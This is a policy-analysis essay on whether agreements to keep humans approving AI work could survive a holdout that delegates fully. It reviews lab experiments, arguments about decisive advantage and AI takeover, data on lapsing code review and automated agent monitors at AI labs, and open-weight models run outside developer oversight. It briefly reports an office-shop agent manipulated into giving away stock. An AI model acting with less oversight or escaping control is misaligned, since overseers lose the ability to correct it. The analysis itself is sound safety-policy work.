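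Outsiders joined the strict agreement voluntarily, which seems encouraging for such agreements, but they got nothing from the members' pool while they stayed out. Kosfeld and colleagues point out that this design made it impossible to free ride on other people's membership. In the automation game, by contrast, a firm outside the agreement benefits from every sale that the members' restraint preserves. The experiment therefore contradicts the prediction of small agreements only for cases where the benefits of membership go to members alone. It is closer to Banerjee and Wang's local economy, in which a firm that keeps its staff does better once enough others have kept theirs.

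The outsiders also had no cost advantage over the members, unlike the supermarket chain that delegates fully. No participant could earn more by leaving a group that was already cooperating fully, so the experiment provides little evidence about competition with an actor that gains a real advantage from full delegation.

### A known and an unknown danger threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, replaced gradual benefits with a disaster that strikes everyone. At the University of Magdeburg, 400 students played once, in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1.00 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each player, but if the group fell short of a threshold, every player lost a large sum. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged personal contributions, but neither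 was binding.

In the basic treatment, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. If nine players give 15 chips each, the tenth can save €6 by giving nothing, but then loses €15.75. Nobody gains by defecting alone, so the players only have to trust each other to follow the plan.

In another treatment, the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a spinning wheel determined it afterwards. Each chip above 100 then lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player, or 20 cents with the ordinary return. An expensive chip costs €1 and gains the ten players €2 in total, so together they should buy all 200. But the buyer gets only 20 cents of that, so no player has a reason to buy even one expensive chip.

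The results largely matched this arithmetic. Eight of ten groups avoided disaster when they knew both the threshold and the loss, and all ten did when they knew the threshold but the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20. When only the threshold was unknown, nine groups contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding disaster, and the tenth faced a 93% risk of it. Groups did almost as badly when both the threshold and the loss were uncertain. Average group contributions were 151 chips with a known threshold and 77 with an unknown one, although players proposed higher targets when the threshold was unknown. Of these players, 82% gave less than they had pledged.

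These results support the claim in Roussel and colleagues' model that actors who fear a shared disaster enough will hold back without enforcement, but the players did so only when they knew where the disaster began. Nobody can say how many decisions a society may hand to AI before it loses control of the outcome, or which system would be the first dangerous one. If negotiators are like the students who did not know the threshold, they may give up very little by pledging to keep AI under human control. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, later found that cooperation survives when the range of uncertainty is small but collapses abruptly as the range widens. Better measurement of the danger might therefore not improve cooperation until it narrows the range enough.

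This game had no joining stage, so its only outsiders were players who gave little. In both groups that failed despite a known threshold, one person had broken a pledge. The other nine could have made up even for a player who gave nothing by contributing about 17 chips each, but they learned of the shortfall too late. If a single breach were enough to cause the harm, the others could not have made up for it.

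### Making trade depend on contributions

When fear of disaster is not enough, members could also penalize outsiders. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) tested this in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* with 600 students at two German universities, in groups of five. Players chose 25 times between handing in a red card to contribute and a black card to refuse. The instructions did not mention trade or public goods, but the payoffs represented both.

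In the unlinked game, players kept their gains from trade whether or not they contributed, and contributing always cost 3 tokens. In the linked game, contributors and refusers raised tariffs against each other, so each player kept only the gains from trade with their own side. When trade with each partner was worth 1 token, a lone refuser saved 3 tokens by not contributing but lost 4 in trade, ending up with 13 instead of 14. When it was worth 3 tokens, the refuser ended up with 13 instead of 22. A player did better by contributing only if all four others contributed when gains from trade were low, or at least three did when gains were high.

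The groups played five unlinked rounds and then voted four times on whether to link. Under the unilateral rule, one vote in favour was enough to impose the link on everyone, and nobody had to contribute. Under the multilateral rule, the link needed three votes (four when the gains from trade were low), and those who voted for it had to contribute for the next five rounds.

| Gains from trade | Rule | Groups that linked at the first vote | Groups that linked at the last vote | Contribution rate in linked groups |
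|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unilateral | 100% | 75% | 58–72% |
| Low | Multilateral | 40% | 75% | 97–100% |
| High | Unilateral | 80% | 80% | 85–94% |
| High | Multilateral | 50% | 95% | 98–100% |

The multilateral rule took hold more slowly but was far more reliable. Under the unilateral rule with low gains from trade, about half the attempts to link failed, and after 15 of the 18 failures, groups either kept failing or gave up the link. A third rule, under which the majority could vote for the link without having to contribute, did no better than the unilateral one. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (2022), which appears to report the same experiment, that success requires both a majority and a commitment by that majority.

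These results fit the formal finding that a large enough penalty on outsiders can keep everyone in. They also make a participation clause with a threshold below full membership look more promising. In the automation game, a threshold of five firms out of seven brought in exactly five, but in the linked game, once three or four players had committed, the rest earned more by contributing too.

The experimenters chose payoffs that made this possible. For delegation, the loss of trade would have to exceed what a holdout gains from delegating fully, and whether it does depends on the holdout. A criminal group has no tariff preferences to lose, and a large state with a big home market might accept the loss. The experiment also built the penalty into the payoff table, so players didn't have to decide after the vote whether to impose tariffs, or face pressure from exporters to lift them.

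### Small sums, equal players and fresh starts

The Amsterdam players earned an average of €23.90 for about two hours, and the worst possible disaster in Magdeburg cost €20. Nobody knows whether people who reject an unfair deal at a cost of a few cents would do the same on behalf of a country. Players within each experiment had identical endowments and choices, whereas a state with leading AI companies and one that rents its models from abroad would give up very different things. Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against extending even their well-replicated result to places with different cultural traditions.

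A larger difference from an AI race is that no player could win permanently. An outsider in Amsterdam who earned 44 points in one round started the next with 20, like everyone else, and could not invest the extra points in a faster system or use them to stop the others from playing. Members could therefore wait for a holdout to change its mind, and groups that linked late lost only a few rounds' earnings. If full delegation led to a decisive advantage, members could lose everything by waiting.

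The experiments also removed the problem of detection. In Magdeburg, the computer showed the whole group what each player had contributed, and in Amsterdam the rules left members no way to cheat. An agreement to limit AI delegation would have neither safeguard.

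## Arguments and models on whether one full delegator could pull decisively ahead

Unlike a player in the laboratory games, a state that handed all its work to AI might keep its gains and build on them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological or other lead that enables an actor "to achieve complete world domination". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the same definition but doubt that anyone would gain such an advantage.

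Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, collect statements by people who expect such an advantage. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, thinks a lead of a few months could be enough. Applied to a full delegator, their reasoning has four steps:

1. Removing people speeds up work, because the AI no longer waits for anyone.
2. The speed compounds, either because AI systems improve their successors or because the delegator reinvests its extra output.
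3. The lead grows faster than rivals can copy it.
4. The leader converts it into military or economic control over the others.

Most people who argue this way are thinking of AI development. But AI research is also work, and a laboratory that lets AI run its research without human approval is using AI as a full delegator does. A limit on delegation that covered research would therefore be relevant to the argument, even without a cap on training.

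### Whether AI research feeds on itself

How much a human check slows research depends on what else the work has to wait for. Suppose a research cycle takes ten hours: eight for an experiment on a computer cluster, one for an AI to design it and one for a scientist to check the design. Removing the scientist's check makes research 11% faster. If the AI then becomes ten times as fast, the cycle still takes over eight hours. Productivity studies can measure the gain from removing the check, but a decisive lead requires gains to compound.

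Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if a developer stopped adding researchers and chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. On their figures, tripling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 7 points. If each point raised research productivity by about 15%, those 7 points would roughly triple research effort, enough to keep progress going at the same rate. If each point raised productivity by more than that, progress would accelerate without added researchers or chips, and if by less, each round of gains would be smaller than the last.

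Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at around 9% a point, compounded. They base this on reports from Anthropic's engineers that AI made them four times as productive, and on the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so AI research does not yet seem to be self-reinforcing. They also think the gain per point is rising.

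The verdict is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of ten times. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. But technical workers surveyed by METR, an AI evaluation group, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point, below both thresholds. All these figures describe people working with AI, so they don't show what would happen if AI worked without them.

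Acceleration could also remain narrow, with AI getting much better at tasks that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, while the rest of the economy benefits little. Shortages of chips, data or research judgment could stop acceleration altogether. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless warn that if progress does accelerate, small differences in technical skill between developers could become large differences in power.

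### What a six-month head start is worth

Suppose the capability of the best AI systems doubles every four months. A holdout six months ahead then leads by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. If everyone continues at that pace, the factor stays at 2.8. If rivals can copy each advance after four months, they are never more than four months behind, and the factor falls to 2.

The ratio between the holdout's capability and the members' grows only if the holdout improves faster. Suppose both sides start level, and human approval stretches the members' doubling time from four months to six while the holdout's stays at four. Without copying, the holdout is twice as capable as the members after one year, four times after two and eight times after three. If members can copy its advances after four months, it is never more than twice as capable. But if the holdout's doubling time fell to one month,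 members copying with a four-month delay would be behind by a factor of 16.

A member of the agreement that obtained the holdout's best model would catch up in capability but remain slower, because a person would still have to approve what the model did.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind, does its own research, and also closes about a tenth of the gap each month by copying. The leader accelerates as its models help with research. The leader takes 18 months to get from systems that automate programming for AI research to systems that surpass human scientists in every field, and it covers the second half of that distance in the last three months. Running Gan's equations forward with both sides at full speed puts the follower a little over a third of the way along when the leader finishes. By then, copying has cut the follower's delay to just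 under five months, but the capability gap has grown roughly tenfold.

A leader that stops fares better in the same model, because the follower has less and less left to copy and needs 12 months to catch up. A leading state that joined an agreement would therefore not immediately fall behind a weaker holdout. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. Gan's numbers are not measurements and come largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They also concern limits on development, not on use.

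### Outgrowing everyone else

A holdout might also get ahead by growing richer. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), and his argument is about use, because it assumes that AI does most mental and physical work. Output can then buy more labour, which produces more output. In his model an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches

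Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

after time t, where k sets how strongly growth feeds on size. Larger economies grow faster. If one country produces 60% of world output and everyone else trades as a single bloc, the country's share is 67% once its output has doubled, 86% after a tenfold increase and 98% after a hundredfold one.

The simple version assumes no trade between the two sides, no copying and the same k for both. Under it, a country with 25% of world output, as the United States has now, would lose to a bloc of all the others. Davidson thinks the AI leader could still pass 50%, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. He admits that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much. The formula also reaches infinity on a fixed date, so it can describe only a phase of growth. Once the leader ran into the limits of technology, the others would catch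 up, unless the leader had already seized something they could not replace. Davidson's example is the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the earth.

The model is partly reassuring for an agreement, because members that trade with one another count as one large economy. A holdout with a fifth of world output would outgrow them only if full delegation made its k more than four times theirs. Outgrowing the rest of the world would be even harder for a single company. Davidson calculates that a firm with $1 trillion of machinery would have to double it every month for nine months to overtake the roughly $400 trillion held by the rest of the world. He originally expected doubling to take about a year, but has since come to find faster doubling more plausible.

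The objection Davidson takes most seriously is copying. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside whichever country leads, so its companies would earn the most by selling AI services abroad. Foreign factories, such as Germany's, would then build the new machines. To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader would have to forbid many of those sales. If it did, members' companies would lose few customers to it while it pulled ahead, so lost customers would be a poor warning of a decisive lead.

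### Leaks, theft and the absence of people

The evidence up to early 2025 favours the view that copiers can keep up with a leader. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Some of that narrowing may be because scores converge as the leading models approach a test's maximum, and the figures come from before AI did much of the research.

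Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI companies could not stop a determined state from stealing a model. They place the companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only the top level would keep out the most capable states. Rivals can also train their own systems on a commercial model's answers.

Full delegation might close some of these channels. Replying to Davidson on the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks would become rare once AI systems had replaced the researchers, because no human would know the secrets or be in a position to spy. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument is speculative, but if it is right, removing people could protect a lead as well as create one. Someone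 could still break into the chips holding the model.

### From a lead to control

Those who think one state could pull decisively ahead expect advanced AI to find an enemy's nuclear submarines, shoot down its missiles or disable its command systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that this may take a very large lead. If AI capability rises in small steps, a state at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29.

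The United States once had a lead of this sort in a single weapon, which brought it influence but not control. It was the only nuclear power from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. During those years the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its grip on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The American stockpile was small for most of that time, the Red Army could have overrun much of Europe, and Soviet spies had obtained the design of the plutonium bomb.

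Unlike the bomb, AI might help to build its own successor. One doubling every four months amounts to a factor of about 4,000 over four years, the length of the nuclear monopoly, so that monopoly is a poor guide to how long an AI lead would have to last. The bomb was also too destructive to use for most purposes, whereas a cyberattack that disabled an opponent's weapons might kill nobody.

Unlike the United States in 1945, an AI leader would face nuclear-armed rivals. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that rivals could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and coauthors are less sure than Fearon, and compare the question to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

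Industrial capacity also matters, because an army still needs someone to build large numbers of drones and other weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who conclude from earlier general-purpose technologies that states are unlikely to turn AI advances quickly into military dominance. Ding has argued more broadly that great powers rise more by spreading a new technology through their whole economy than by inventing it first.

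Ding's argument is reassuring about a race to train the best model but less so about delegation, because members would restrict wide adoption and a holdout would not. A holdout with second-rate models could gain on members by using those models everywhere. But adoption on that scale has usually taken decades, which would give members time to notice and respond.

### If the delegator loses control

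These arguments assume that the holdout's government still controls its AI systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very rapid self-improvement would make loss of control more likely, and a government that cannot direct its systems cannot use them to its advantage. Full delegation adds to the danger because nobody checks individual steps, so the people nominally in charge may discover a failure only through its consequences.

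In Gan's scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with about 40% if regulators cap the risk. As in the race between leader and laggard, such a risk deters only a government that believes in it. The risk of losing control is a sound reason to doubt that full delegation would benefit a government, but because nobody has measured that risk, it can't be relied on to deter one.

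If the holdout lost control of a powerful AI system, members would face a system that no government directs instead of a rival government. This is a single-breach harm, so members' own restraint would not protect them from it. Only a milder failure would work in their favour. If the holdout's AI made expensive mistakes that nobody caught, members would benefit from having kept their human checkers.

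### A lead large enough to make others defect

Members could abandon an agreement long before anyone was able to dominate them. For the supermarkets, a saving of 2 on every 100 of sales was enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the incentives for two states with payoffs in which only the order matters:

| View of the race | Both hold back | One races alone | Left behind by a racer | Both race |
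|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proponents of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the first two rows, a state does better by racing whatever the other state does. In the last row, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So one holdout is enough to bring the other state back into the race, even though neither expects to dominate.

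This result depends on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum keeping the payoff for the state left behind at 0 throughout. If a racer probably cannot dominate anyone, being left behind should also be less harmful. If that payoff were above 1, a state would do better to hold back even while the other raced. How much a member loses by coming second may therefore matter more than how much the winner gains.

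Fear of a lead can have the same effect as a real one. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, warn that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Members would also struggle to tell a lead that only costs them money from one about to become decisive. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI research can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and it can also advance rapidly without ever becoming self-amplifying. Members can wait or pay the holdout to join if its lead only costs them money, but if the lead is about to compound, they could lose the chance to respond by waiting.

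## Measured gains from delegating fully in firms, research and war

A holdout's advantage over a signatory is the extra output it gets by dropping human checks, minus what it loses to errors those checks would have caught. Most published figures instead compare work with AI to work without it. A signatory would share most of the gain they measure, because it could use AI for nearly everything and still keep its checks.

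Suppose a software team needs eight hours to produce a change with AI, and a colleague needs two more to check it. Without the check, the team gets 25% more done for the same labour. If AI then makes production ten times as fast, checking takes up most of the remaining time, and a team that skips it produces 3.5 times as much as one that doesn't. Skipping the check pays off only if

e × c < r

where r is the time a check takes, e is the share of changes with a fault that the checker would have caught, and c is the time each such fault costs later. With a two-hour check and faults in 5% of changes, a fault must cost less than 40 hours. The speed of the AI does not appear in this condition. Faster AI therefore raises the reward for skipping the check where skipping already pays, but it does nothing to make skipping safer.

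Nearly all the available measurements concern the use of AI, although some of that use is research that produces new models.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

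Not all of that increase is due to AI. The developers started using it at different times, so He and colleagues could compare each developer's output before and after starting with that of co-workers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times, but developers chose when and how heavily to use AI, so the exact size is uncertain. The company also paid for unlimited AI use and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. In older repositories, the gain was about 12% and could be due to chance.

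The estimate deliberately includes whatever the company gained by relaxing its reviews. The number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. About half of all pull requests got an approval without comment throughout.

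He and colleagues do not estimate how much output the relaxation added, but these figures allow a rough calculation. If reviewers could not have handled any more work, pull requests would have grown about 2.4 times instead of 3.1 times had human review stayed at 89%. Relaxing the standard therefore allowed about 31% more output. If the standard was a written comment from a person, the same calculation gives 86%. Both estimates are probably too high for a signatory that plans ahead, because it could train more reviewers or move developers from writing code to checking it.

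The effect on errors is harder to estimate. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and the same developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss defects that surface late and code that becomes hard to maintain. No group of developers in the study worked without any human review, so the results reflect reduced review and may not hold where review is removed entirely.

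Some open-source projects have gone further. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without visible AI involvement, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower. It was below 30% for "fleet operators", contributors who run many agents. But the same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so some of these contributors already had little oversight. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI were closed without explicit review, and that those from contributors with little stake in the code went through faster than those from core members. A signatory that promised to keep people in charge of its software would have to restore checks that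 its programmers have already dropped.

### From written code to releases and profits

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched over 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with records of their AI use. They measured saved code changes, which do not necessarily lead to more products. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of changes by 40%. Adding agents that work interactively with the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Relative to the previous step, interactive agents added about 71% more changes and autonomous agents about 17%. The latter figure is the closest thing to a large-scale measurement of what unattended work adds. Developers gained much more from working with capable AI than from letting it work unattended, at least while autonomous agents were new.

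The 180% shrank to 50% for the number of projects and 30% for actual releases, as Demirer and colleagues report. They explain this by human bottlenecks, and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. At an elasticity of zero, extra AI would be useless without extra human effort. To illustrate how strong a limit 0.25 is, suppose that AI work A and human effort H start at 1 and count equally. Output is then

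(½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI work rises to 2.8 times its starting level and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26%. A holdout that could also hand the human half to AI would raise output to the full 2.8 times, which is the best argument in the data for expecting a large gain from full delegation. But the human half of releasing software includes deciding what to build and finding out what users want, as well as reviewing code. Removing only the reviewer would therefore capture just part of the gain, and removing everyone would help only if AI could do the rest of the work too.

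Producers cannot control part of the bottleneck. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. A company that delegated everything to AI would still have to compete for the same customers' attention.

There is even less evidence of gains in company profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that eight in ten respondents thought AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. The figure was 39% in the previous year's survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations, and IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of respondents were using agents at scale in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. All of these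 answers are self-reported, and gains within each company could have grown even though the share of companies reporting them did not. Competition could also lead companies to pass the savings on to customers, as it did when the supermarket chain cut its prices. The survey therefore cannot rule out that a company keeping its human checks would lose customers to one that doesn't, but it gives no sign that delegating companies are making unusual profits yet.

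### Research inside AI companies

The case for a decisive lead rests mainly on AI research, where the companies themselves are the best-informed sources. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. These figures measure effort, and OpenAI cautions that the overall pace of research probably won't keep up with them.

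Its most useful figure for judging full delegation covers tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People intervened at least once in over half of those that agents completed successfully in the previous six months. If every intervention was necessary, agents working unattended would have failed at more than half of the tasks they completed. Some people may have intervened only out of impatience, so the true share could be smaller. A holdout could make up for these failures by running more attempts, but would then need a way to recognise the successful ones without a person. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out uncertain cases, which may be the ones where a person's judgment matters most.

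Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development its model Claude performs. At level 3 on the index's scale, AI collaborates under close direction. At level 4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5, it does everything from finding the problem to putting the solution into use. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at level 4 in 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did not reach level 5 in any of it. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from internal records such as chat messages.

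According to the same release, people now see little of the work. Anthropic's busiest internal platform ran about 30,000 agents at any one time, and in August they made over a billion decisions. An automated monitor screened every action and blocked about one in 47,000. Each week, a second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review and passed about 50 to people.

A rule that a person must approve every step would stop this kind of research. Approving a billion decisions a month, at ten seconds each, would take about 17,000 full-time staff. But if a person only had to set each task and approve its result, Anthropic could perhaps comply without great loss, since its agents still work under some human direction. The holdout's advantage in research is therefore potentially enormous if signatories must approve every step, but unproven if they need only approve goals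 and results.

Few outsiders have checked the companies' claims. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

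Kirgis and colleagues came closest to testing full delegation directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a very small sample, and a grader who has spent months on one approach may undervalue another. Even so, the result fits OpenAI's statement that people still choose its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. A laboratory that removed those people today would probably get a lot of competent engineering on poorly chosen problems.

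OpenAI also provides a rare measurement of how self-restraint affects a laboratory. On 7 August it confined work on its Astra model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning, a form of training, fell by 59.2% for models of that class and rose by 17.2% for other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline. The restriction applied to developing models rather than delegating work to them. The result suggests that a narrow limit may leave a laboratory using almost as much computing power as before, though nobody has measured how much progress was lost.

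### Freelance projects and an office shop

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on whole jobs, whereas studies of developers and researchers measure parts of jobs. It used 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, animation and data analysis. In October 2025 the best agent produced work that a client would have accepted in only 2.5% of them. A buyer who didn't check the work would have received mostly unusable results. The agents in that first round are now several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to what an agent could do in late 2026.

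Running a business also requires resisting people who want to take advantage of it. In spring 2025 Anthropic let Claude manage a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with people doing only the physical work. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money. Claude sold some goods below cost and let staff talk it into discounts. Later versions, with newer models and better tools, did better at Anthropic, but when the *Wall Street Journal* put one in its newsroom that December, reporters persuaded it to give away much of its stock. These were small trials with playful customers, so they are weak evidence about how an agent would perform in a supermarket's purchasing department. But they do point to a risk that productivity studies leave out. If a holdout's agents bargain unattended with outsiders, the outsiders can study their weaknesses, and a trick that works once can work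 many times before anyone notices.

### Drones that steer themselves in Ukraine

In Ukraine, pilots steer small attack drones over a video link, and jamming often breaks the link before the drone arrives. With machine guidance, the pilot can mark a target and let software fly the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. One or two drones could then do what had taken eight or nine. These are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and both sides have changed their drones and jammers many times since.

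The gain is large, but it comes from doing without the radio link. A person still finds the target, decides to attack it and launches the drone. An army bound to have a person approve each strike could use the same guidance, so almost none of the gain would be an advantage for holdouts. Armies can also counter jamming without full delegation. They connect the drone to its pilot with a thin fibre-optic cable that cannot be jammed, which keeps the pilot in control to the end, though the cable limits the drone's range and adds weight.

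Removing the person who chooses the target would matter more where human approval is impossible or too slow. A drone that searches for targets beyond radio range cannot ask for approval. An operator who needs a minute to assess each target can approve 60 an hour, which is enough for single drones but far too slow for a swarm of 600. An air-defence battery may have only seconds to respond. A holdout could gain a good deal in these cases. But there appear to be no public figures comparing autonomous and human target selection under the same conditions, and the errors could include attacks on the army's own troops. The size of the military advantage from full delegation, as distinct from machine guidance, is therefore unknown.

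### Where the check is likely to disappear first

Delegators have the most reason to stop checking an AI's work where mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. Much software is like this because a team can reverse a bad change within minutes, which may be why programmers were the first to let review lapse. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck there. Automated review could help. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that, according to Anthropic, an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. Since those bugs had passed the company's existing checks, a signatory might do best to use both human and automated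 review.

Open-ended research is different, because a laboratory may need months to discover that it has pursued the wrong question. Each error there does serious damage, even if errors are rare. Errors in decisions on disability benefits are also serious, but the claimant suffers most of the harm. A ministry that counts only its own expenses will find it worthwhile to drop the check long before doing so benefits society. A holdout's measured gains could therefore look large precisely because other people suffer from its mistakes.

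The figures are changing within months. He and colleagues note that the largest field study of experienced open-source developers found that AI from early 2025 made them 19% slower. By April 2026 their own company was seeing gains of around 50%. At OpenAI, agents' total running time was below human working time until June 2026, but about three times human working time by mid-August. Signatories could share these increases in the use of AI. But as production gets faster and people still read at the same speed, checking takes up a growing share of the time. Even if skipping it gives only a small advantage today, that advantage could become large without any change in how often AI makes mistakes.

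## Measurements of open-weight models and locally run agents

The agents in the company reports above run on the servers of a few firms. A government that joined an agreement could order those firms to hold an agent's work until a person had approved it. But someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can use an agent without going through such a firm. How much this weakens a limit on delegation depends on how good open-weight models are, what it takes to run them and how many people do so.

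### What a release hands over

A trained model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send requests, and the developer can record or refuse them, ban a customer, or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, usually with the small programs that load them and often without the training data. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without sending anything back to the developer.

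The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, by downloading it from a public website and running it on cloud servers under CAISI's control (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Z.ai could not see or refuse the questions, or switch the model off. A supermarket chain could delegate its purchasing to GLM-5.2 in the same way, and a regulator would not find out by watching Z.ai.

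A developer can take down a model's download page, but existing copies keep working. It can also set conditions of use in a licence. Moonshot, another Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. But someone has to find an offender before a court can enforce a licence.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes the permanence of open-weight releases as both a benefit and a risk. A hospital that builds on an open model knows that no supplier can change or discontinue it. But a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release can no longer monitor or ban users, or withdraw the model.

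### How many months behind

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared open and closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index in May 2026. They found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months, or about 7 points. The lag for a single model can differ from the average. For example, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google released the closed Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, so differences of about a month between estimates mean little.

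AISI measured how well models work without help in one field, cyberattacks. The first test had 70 short tasks, graded from novice to expert, and each model had five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. The second test was an attack on a simulated company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. These results put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such tests. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

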